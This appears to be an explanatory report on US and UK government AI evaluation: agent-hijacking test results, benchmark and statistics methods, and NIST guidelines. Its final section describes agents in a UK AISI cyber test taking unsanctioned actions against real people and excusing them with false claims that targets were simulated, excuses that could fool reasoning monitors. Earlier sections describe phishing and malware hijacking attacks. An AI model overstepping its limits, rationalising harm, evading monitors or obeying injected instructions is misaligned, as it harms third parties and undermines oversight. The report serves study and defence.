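CAISI fixed faults in AgentDojo, publicly released its improvements, and added more dangerous tasks. In these tasks, the attacker tries to make the agent run an unknown program, send out all of a user's cloud files, or write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet. The September report probably used a similar set-up, since its hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in simulation.

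Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than the American frontier models. That ratio means little without the underlying rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that attempts to steal two-factor login codes succeeded 37% of the time against DeepSeek and 4% against the American models. For phishing, Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports 48% for V3.1 and zero for the leading American model, so a ratio can't be calculated.

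The attack success rate also depends heavily on the attacks used. Against an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI staff then developed attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had kept aside, and the rate rose to 81%. A model may therefore resist well-known attacks only because its developer prepared it for them.

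CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would succeed more than 99.99% of the time (1 − 0.43^25). So some attacks must hardly ever work on some tasks, even when repeated, while others nearly always work. CAISI recommends reporting results for each malicious task separately, because an agent that sends a harmless email to a stranger does far less damage than one that runs a malicious program.

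### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that CAISI did not test the two groups of models under the same conditions. According to Ticong, it ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, whereas people normally reach closed American models through the developer's own service, which may add filters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, explains that testing downloaded weights shows how the model would behave for somebody who hosts it themselves. It also warns that tests of the Chinese developers' own services could give different results, particularly on security and safeguards. The explanation is reasonable for a company that wants to run the model on its own servers, but less useful to someone who uses DeepSeek's app.

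The test of political narratives covered only the Chinese Communist Party's positions, so it cannot show whether American models favour other governments' views. Its results also depend on language. In a version with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, a difference that averaging over languages can hide.

Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on CAISI's private benchmarks. Publishing the questions would let them do so, but the questions could then end up in training data, and a model might score well because it had seen the answers.

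CAISI is not known to have replied directly to criticism of the 2025 report, but it did improve the hijacking test. In the newer version, HijackEval, testers use practice tasks to find which of 31 public attacks works best against each model, then measure the success rate on fresh tasks. An automated system also searches for new attacks tailored to each model.

In this test, no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, a model made by the Beijing company Z.ai. It resisted the tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American ones. The tailored attacks covered one malicious task and one route of entry, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust. Even so, the result suggests that DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was not a general property of Chinese models.

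### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it similar to GPT-5, about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI compared the model with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, seven of which appear here.

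| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
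| FrontierScience | Scientific reasoning | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine such different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions, and estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

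A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts capability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 received 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 999 and V4 Pro 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of success are about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

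The eight-month lag comes almost entirely from the first three rows of the table. V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 in mathematics and on FrontierScience, so a university that wants help with mathematics would learn little from the eight-month figure. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was V4 Pro's only test of abstract reasoning, so that benchmark accounts for a fifth of the result.

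To avoid a biased selection, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek had not reported results on the three tests where its model did worst. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking exercises from only some of the tasks, so that score is less certain.

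The 2025 finding on cost did not hold for V4 Pro, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. The difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. Irregular's cost per success includes money spent on failed attempts and might have produced a different ranking.

UK AISI found a somewhat smaller gap when it looked at cyber capabilities alone. In July 2026 it reported that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit the more recent range, as it judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

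### Kimi K3

The newest model report, from 23 July 2026, is the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It assesses how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. The two bodies tested the model a week after its release and shortly before the planned publication of its weights.

One test was ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each weakness into a working attack, and it earns credit for every stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on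 any.

The other test was "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's average is close to the 16 steps that UK AISI reported for Opus 4.6 in April, but Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The two bodies concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it initial access.

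This assessment was quick and included few tests, partly because of how the model was hosted at the time. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The 100-million-token limit on the cyber range may also have lowered the performance of a model that needs many tokens, and UK AISI has acknowledged that its set-up probably slightly underestimates open-weight models. A higher token limit could therefore narrow the gap on the range but seems unlikely to close it.

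Academics clearly influenced these results, mostly through their public benchmarks. Carnegie Mellon researchers built ExploitBench, without which CAISI would have had no overall cyber score for Kimi K3. The exercises in CTF-Archive-Diamond come from a training platform at Arizona State University.

### The agreements with American developers

CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test closed models, which it gets through voluntary agreements such as those of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Very little of this testing becomes public because CAISI reports its results to the developers in confidence. In a June 2026 NIST list of CAISI's news, the last reports devoted to an American model are from late 2024 and cover joint tests with the British institute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, American models have appeared in CAISI's publications mainly as a comparison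 group for Chinese ones. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI measured the capabilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off.

Publicly describing a weakness could help attackers before the developer has fixed it, so there is a good reason for confidentiality. But as a result, outside researchers can read at length about the faults of Chinese models while having no way to check what CAISI found in American ones, or whether the developers acted on those findings.

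### Scale AI and OpenMined

Research agreements let outside bodies help design the tests. Scale AI, which builds evaluations for businesses and governments, signed one in February 2025. The agreement's first result was DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions released in autumn 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

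DualChem deals with ambiguous requests. Many chemical procedures can produce either a useful or a dangerous substance, so a model cannot simply refuse every question about them. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts' ratings. Models usually answered questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

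Scale says it wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model's help. Accuracy on exam-style questions is only indirect evidence of that. A direct test would compare novices who use a model with those who do not.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale contributed the staff and experience to build the test. CAISI gained a private benchmark whose questions models are unlikely to have seen. No published CAISI evaluation is known to have used it yet. Scale has a commercial interest in presenting the project as a model for others, since its policy chief told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any area the government wanted.

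OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without exposing it, signed a research agreement with CAISI in 2026. The agreement could be useful where a developer will not share its model and an evaluator will not share its questions. No public result is known so far, so the agreement is evidence that a non-profit can secure an agreement with CAISI, but not that its involvement has changed anything.

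### What happened to the centre in 2026

The government hired a new CAISI director in April 2026 and fired them within days, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

The April dismissal did not stop publication. The centre published its report on V4 Pro on 1 May, on GLM-5.2 on 17 July and on Kimi K3 on 23 July. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. By then OpenAI had also called for the government to give the centre more money and support. The centre's name changed in autumn, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI".

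As of 24 November, the newest report on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, was still the one on GLM-5.2. The page is incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K3 report, but there is no sign elsewhere that model reports have resumed. The four months since the Kimi K3 report would not prove a halt on their own, because CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro were more than four and a half months apart. The questions from Congress and the Associated Press story, which appeared in November, are stronger evidence. UK AISI kept publishing results on new models, including GPT-6 Astra in September.

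The centre kept publishing guidelines after its model reports stopped, including practices for AI incidents in October 2026, and Scale released DualChem. The story's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is true of its model evaluations but not of all its work. No official explanation is known. The second director's resignation may have contributed, or the government may have decided to keep results private, but neither has been established.

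### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre reports informally to a White House office. Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could change or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, told the agency she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such roles. Others think a centre closer to the president could gain influence and perhaps money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

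A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director could use a powerful backer. But the informality of the arrangement is a problem, because outsiders would find it hard to learn whether a White House instruction had delayed or changed a report. No evidence has emerged that this has happened. The centre was never strictly independent of politics. It belongs to a government department, and its 2025 DeepSeek report came out alongside a cabinet secretary's praise for American dominance.

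In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre by law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. After the committee's vote, the bill still needed approval from the full House and the Senate.

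A law would make it harder for a president to abolish or redirect the centre. Legal status alone would not protect individual findings or require the centre to publish them. Another bill that the committee approved would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, which could matter as much to outside researchers in practice.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that agencies should therefore oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. Developers now usually choose their own assessors, which gives the assessors a reason not to offend them. Under the proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers,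 who would pay fees into a common fund.

Such a system could offer outside researchers accreditation, money and regular access without requiring a research agreement with CAISI. But the fee scheme is voluntary, so developers could stay out, and those with a lot to hide would have little reason to join. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the White House could try to influence evaluations through the rules for accrediting and assigning auditors.

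## How NIST wrote its guideline on benchmark evaluations

CAISI's reports on Chinese models rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Two laboratories can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark if they word the instructions differently, or if one allows more attempts or more working time. On 30 January 2026 CAISI published a draft guideline on how to run such tests, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, gives as its reason that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were "only beginning to emerge".

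In an automated benchmark evaluation, software gives tasks to a model and marks the answers, sometimes using a second language model. CAISI considers the method particularly useful for organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that the method can't answer every question about an AI system. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at independent testing organisations. It drew on its own evaluations with American developers and on NIST's research on measurement.

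### The earlier guideline on misuse

CAISI had tried to write a guideline before. In July 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it published a first draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes the text as best practices for developers to manage the risk that people will deliberately use their models to cause harm. The institute published a second draft in January 2025 and accepted public comments until 15 March.

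The institute received its new name and mandate in June. NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-1, but CAISI still cites it in the draft of AI 800-2.

AI 800-1 advises developers on managing a danger, while AI 800-2 advises evaluators on measuring any property of a model. Measurement is closer to NIST's traditional work and probably easier to defend under an administration that dropped the word "safety" from the centre's name.

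### From the objective to the test run

AI 800-2 contains nine practices in three stages. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through them in order.

The first practice is to define what the evaluation should measure. A company choosing a model to summarise its contracts mostly needs to know how the model performs on average, while a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know the most the model can do. CAISI therefore lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes assessments. It also distinguishes objectives that suit automated benchmarks from those that need another method. The draft focuses on capabilities, but CAISI notes that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness (how well a system performs when circumstances change).

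Next, the evaluator selects a benchmark that meets the objective. One danger is contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. If no benchmark fits, somebody has to build one, as Scale AI did with its chemistry questions for CAISI.

The second stage covers the test itself. The evaluator designs a protocol, the full set of conditions under which the model will work, with four principles in mind:

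- comparability between models
- external validity, meaning that the result should also hold outside the test
- control of costs
- getting good performance out of the model

These principles can conflict. If evaluators tailor the instructions to each model, each can perform at its best, but it is harder to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the instructions.

For AI agents, the protocol also has to specify the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. It has to set limits on tokens, time and cost, and say when an open-ended task should stop. These limits can affect scores considerably. In UK AISI's cyber tests, recent models solved more tasks with larger budgets. CAISI advises evaluators to document such settings and discusses sensitivity analyses, in which evaluators change a setting, such as the wording of a question,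 and see how much the score changes. Evaluators should then track their results and look for bugs, because a fault in the testing software can easily look like a weakness in the model.

In the last stage, the evaluator analyses the scores, shares the details and reports the conclusions. CAISI suggests considering results for individual questions as well as the overall average, and describes the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. It also says evaluators should qualify their claims, so that they don't present a score on one set of chemistry questions as a measure of the model's knowledge of science. How far they can generalise from a score depends partly on statistics.

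### How uncertain a score is

Suppose that a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly. Its score is 70%, but it would probably have scored somewhat differently on another 200 questions of the same kind. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, then:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.032

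The standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The evaluator multiplies it by 1.96 to get a 95% interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. The result is 70% plus or minus 6.4 points, or roughly 64% to 76%.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the evaluator might ask each of the 200 questions five times. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 answers are correct. Using 1,000 as n in the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too small because the answers cover only 200 different questions. If these questions happen to be easier than usual, repeating them will not reveal that.

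A correct calculation separates two sources of variation. Some questions are harder for the model than others, and the model may also succeed or fail at the same question by chance. Call the variation between questions B and the variation within a question W. For a model with a 70% score, the two add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With k attempts at each question:

standard error = √((B + W ÷ k) ÷ n)

More attempts reduce only the part that comes from W. With invented but plausible values of 0.15 for B and 0.06 for W, five attempts at each question reduce the standard error from 3.2 to 2.8 points, and unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 2.7.

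The mistaken calculation assumes no variation between questions, so its error of 1.4 points is correct only if the model has exactly a 70% chance on every question. At the other extreme, a model that always answers the same 140 questions correctly and always fails the other 60 has no variation within questions, so repeating them adds nothing and the error stays at 3.2 points. Real benchmarks contain both easy and hard questions, so their results lie between these extremes.

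### What NIST's statistical report adds

On 19 February 2026, during the public comment period for AI 800-2, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without saying what it represents. According to NIST's *New Report*, the figure could mean benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

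The best estimate may be the same 70% in both cases, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy it does not matter whether the 200 questions are typical, because the evaluator makes no claim about any others. The variation between questions therefore drops out, and the standard error becomes √(W ÷ (k × n)). With the invented values of B and W, the example gives these standard errors:

| What the evaluator wants to know | One attempt per question | Five attempts per question |
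|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 questions | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Accuracy on similar questions in general | 3.2 points | 2.8 points |

The mistaken calculation gives 1.4 points, a figure that is not in the table. It is too small for a claim about similar questions and too large for a claim about only these 200 questions.

The distinction matters when comparing models, because two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, DeepSeek scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the gap is about two questions, which is almost no evidence of which model knows more science.

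NIST's researchers also propose using the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it takes the item response formula that CAISI used to combine DeepSeek V4 Pro's results and adds the assumption that question difficulties follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. With this assumption, researchers can extract more information from the same answers.

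The researchers tested the method on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. This gain in precision depends on the method's assumptions being reasonable. If they are wrong, a narrow interval may give false confidence. The method offers some ways to check the assumptions, and these checks can also expose problems in the benchmark. For instance, the difficulty labels that GPQA-Diamond's question writers assigned were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

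Separating the two kinds of variation can also help an evaluator decide whether to spend a budget on new questions or repeated attempts. A group of models scored about 83% on average on two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether a logical argument is valid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent when they repeated the same table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. An evaluator who wanted a more precise result would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task and from repeated attempts on the logic task.

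### What outsiders asked for

CAISI asked the public which practices were missing or wrong, which experts had already established, and when other methods would work better than benchmarks. Anyone could reply by email until 31 March 2026.

The Princeton University researchers wanted NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective alongside capability. They had studied 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They divided reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent can predict its own failures) and safety (how much harm those failures do). Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers called these findings preliminary, and the study predates the models released in 2026.

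The researchers' most practical request is to make repetition a basic requirement. They run each task five times themselves. CAISI's draft presents the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but repeated runs also show whether an agent's failures are predictable. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks can still be useful, because its owner can keep it away from those tasks. The owner can't do that with an agent that also scores 70% but fails unpredictably.

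CAISI's approach makes sense if the evaluator only wants the average. With enough money for 1,000 answers, asking 1,000 different questions once each gives a standard error of 1.4 points, half that of asking 200 questions five times each. But asking each question once doesn't show how consistent the answers are. Evaluators have to decide whether they need the average or a measure of consistency before they choose the number of attempts, so the researchers' proposal to name reliability under the first practice seems more useful than a fixed rule about repetition.

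They also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort predictability scores more than accuracy scores. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed tasks with known marking errors from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

A different criticism came from eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology. NFHA had applied the draft to a test of whether language models show racial bias when recommending homes to buyers. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the groups argue that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. A technically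 sound evaluation can miss discrimination if nobody planned to look for it.

For systems used in areas such as housing, lending and employment, the groups asked NIST to add two tests to the first practice. One checks whether a model gives different answers to otherwise identical requests from people of different demographic groups. The other checks whether its results disadvantage a protected group overall. The groups also wanted evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect such differences, and asked NIST to support new benchmarks for these areas.

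In NFHA's own test, people who read the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The test also relied on a second model to mark the answers, so it would break if that model's provider withdrew it.

Several of the groups' proposals would "require" things of evaluators, but a voluntary guideline cannot impose requirements. NIST could rewrite them as recommendations, but political obstacles would remain. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told NIST to remove references to diversity from its AI Risk Management Framework, so the agency probably could not judge the request on its technical merits alone.

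The Box Commons, an organisation that promotes independent credentials for AI agents, sent a third comment, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). It praised the draft's treatment of agents but pointed out that an agent can pass tests of capability and security and still behave unsafely, for example by continuing a conversation with a user in crisis instead of involving a person. It also asked for advice on certification, on reports for readers without technical training, such as insurers, and on when to repeat an evaluation. The last request looks easy to meet, since UK AISI published a list of occasions for testing in 2024.

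### Whether the comments changed the guideline

More than eight months after the comment deadline, NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2 or a response to the comments. Without a later text to compare with the three comments, nobody can measure their influence.

The draft is already in use as a reference. In July 2026, the international network of AI institutes published its own document on good practice, NAAIMES (2026), which refers readers to AI 800-2 and other sources for evaluations of agents instead of covering them itself. One of those sources is work by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton researchers whose study underlies the university's comment. Official guidance therefore cites their research, but this does not show that their comment influenced NIST.

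On 24 November 2026, CAISI published a draft on evaluating uplift, which is how much a model's help improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comments for 90 days, until 22 February 2027, compared with 60 days for AI 800-2. The draft is numbered SP 2400-801, so a final version of AI 800-2 might also appear under a different number.

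Even a final text would not settle who had influenced it. If it advised evaluators to separate variation between questions from variation within them, that advice might well have appeared without the Princeton researchers' comment. They asked for this on 31 March, but NIST had already demonstrated the method in AI 800-3 in February, and the draft itself mentions both sources of variation. A chapter on discrimination testing or certification would be better evidence of outside influence, because the commenters described these as gaps in the draft.

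CAISI also said it did not plan to publish the comments, although it warned that the emails might be subject to public disclosure. The three comments are available because their senders put them online. If companies asked for the opposite changes in private, outsiders would not know. NIST was somewhat more open in August 2026, when it invited comments on AI 200-2, a draft framework for designing tests of AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) warns that the agency may release the comments and asks people to leave out proprietary information.

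Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank about problems in their own testing that NIST would find hard to learn about otherwise. But NIST could accept confidential annexes and publish the rest, or at least publish a table of the main requests with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. American agencies generally have to respond to significant comments when they make binding regulations, but not when they write voluntary guidelines, so NIST can choose whether to respond to the comments on AI 800-2.

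### Workshops, the consortium and zero drafts

People who comment on a draft respond to a text that officials have already structured, but NIST also collects evidence earlier. For AI 800-4, a report from the first half of 2026 on monitoring AI systems after deployment, NIST combined workshops for practitioners with a systematic literature review, in which researchers use a defined procedure to find and select publications.

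Workshops and literature reviews complement each other. Companies that run AI systems often know about problems that nobody has written up, and they can describe them at a workshop. A literature review lets academics contribute without an invitation or a trip to Washington, and its citations show which publications NIST used. Workshop findings are harder to trace to one participant, particularly at large events. More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

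Member organisations of the NIST consortium have a continuing role through its task groups, one of which deals with the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. NIST planned this group for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. Its members gave feedback on the October 2026 practices for AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A small group can discuss details that would be lost among hundreds of emails, but researchers whose institutions are not members can't take part. Without published records of the meetings, outsiders also can't tell which members asked for what.

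NIST offers early texts, called zero drafts, to private standards organisations, and aims to influence the standards that other bodies will adopt. If an outside researcher persuades NIST to include a testing method in a draft, the standards committee may still remove it, and companies can usually afford to send more people to the committee than universities can. But a method that stays in the final standard may reach many more users than it would through a NIST guideline.

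No zero draft is yet known to have become a finished standard, so there is no result to assess, and NIST would also need a method for assessing one. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report written for NIST, finds no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, proposes tracking standards development from its inputs to its outcomes and comparing those affected by a standard with a group that is not. A full study can be expensive, though existing data may reduce the cost. A simpler first step would be to compare a zero draft with the resulting standard, which would show which passages survived but not whether the standard was beneficial.

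In July 2026 NIST gave researchers with their own data a more direct way to contribute. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, organisations and individuals can submit original datasets and evaluation tasks, which NIST keeps private. Contributors then receive measurements of how leading models performed on a test that includes their own questions, so they can see what their work added. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the programme begins with models that process both images and text.

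## Guidance written after AI agents exceeded their instructions in tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI took actions on the internet that their operators had not intended. By mid-October, British and American bodies had both published papers on how to prevent and handle such incidents. This advice came much faster than NIST's benchmark guideline, which NIST worked on for most of 2026 without publishing a final version.

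### The incident at the UK institute

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The data came from a routine cyber evaluation comparing a new simulated network with an older one. The institute had tested seven models on the two networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions, some directed at real people. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it. A person outside the institute blocked the most serious attempt.

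Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs (3%) and none of the other five models' 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity and the runs were therefore not independent.

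The institute contributed to this behaviour by giving the agents open internet access, which an attacker would also have, and by switching off the developers' cyber filters, as it usually did in such tests. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute's technical report lists five possible factors, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. The faulty instructions can't be the full explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the information they needed.

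UK AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier, weaker models open internet access. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

### From disclosure to resumed testing

The institute published its account in August, after notifying GitHub, the software platform the agents had used. It also contacted other affected parties and began discussing an independent review with METR. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, responded to this and similar incidents with a statement calling for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. He warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. UK AISI's general security monitoring had detected the activity only afterwards, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

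UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it would resume them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that several teams had made these changes with the NCSC's support, and that most evaluation work could resume. The institute described this as the first phase, with more work to do.

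Tighter controls on an agent's internet access make tests less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet. One alternative is to simulate the outside world too. The institute published a test of this kind on GPT-6 Astra while it was still strengthening its own security. According to a summary on UK AISI's blog, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

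### Why the model continued

On 23 October the institute published its investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. The main experiment, as the Indian Express describes it, used a "compaction summary", a condensed account of what an agent has done so far, which it can work from during a long task. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the July events, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

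The edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model agreed that an attack would be harmful but went ahead anyway, often justifying this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never wrongly argued that a target was real. Simple confusion should produce both errors, so the researchers described the pattern as "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model finish its task. They found it more often in Mythos 5 than in Anthropic's less capable models, and saw similar unsanctioned behaviour in other models, including GPT-6 Astra.

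A false but plausible excuse can make a harmful action look harmless to a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because of such an excuse. Both statements can be true if another monitor would have caught it, but outsiders can't check whether that is so.

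The experiment varied what the model knew about its target but did not test whether a clear prohibition would have stopped the model, so its results are not evidence against giving agents better instructions. It also covered only cyber tasks, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. The institute had access to Mythos 5's raw reasoning, which it had lacked for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in its earlier study of cheating. Even so, it said it would need more information about the model's training and further experiments to establish what caused the behaviour.

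### The institute's proposals for developers

UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, before the investigation was complete. The prime minister had told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency, and the paper is part of that work. The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that these risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The practices it calls urgent are technical controls for this period, when regulators and customers may have no public product to examine.

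The July incident is an example of such a risk, since nobody could buy the two models in the configurations the institute tested. The changes the institute made afterwards apply to its own evaluations. Developers need comparable controls in more places, because they also run agents during training and for internal work.

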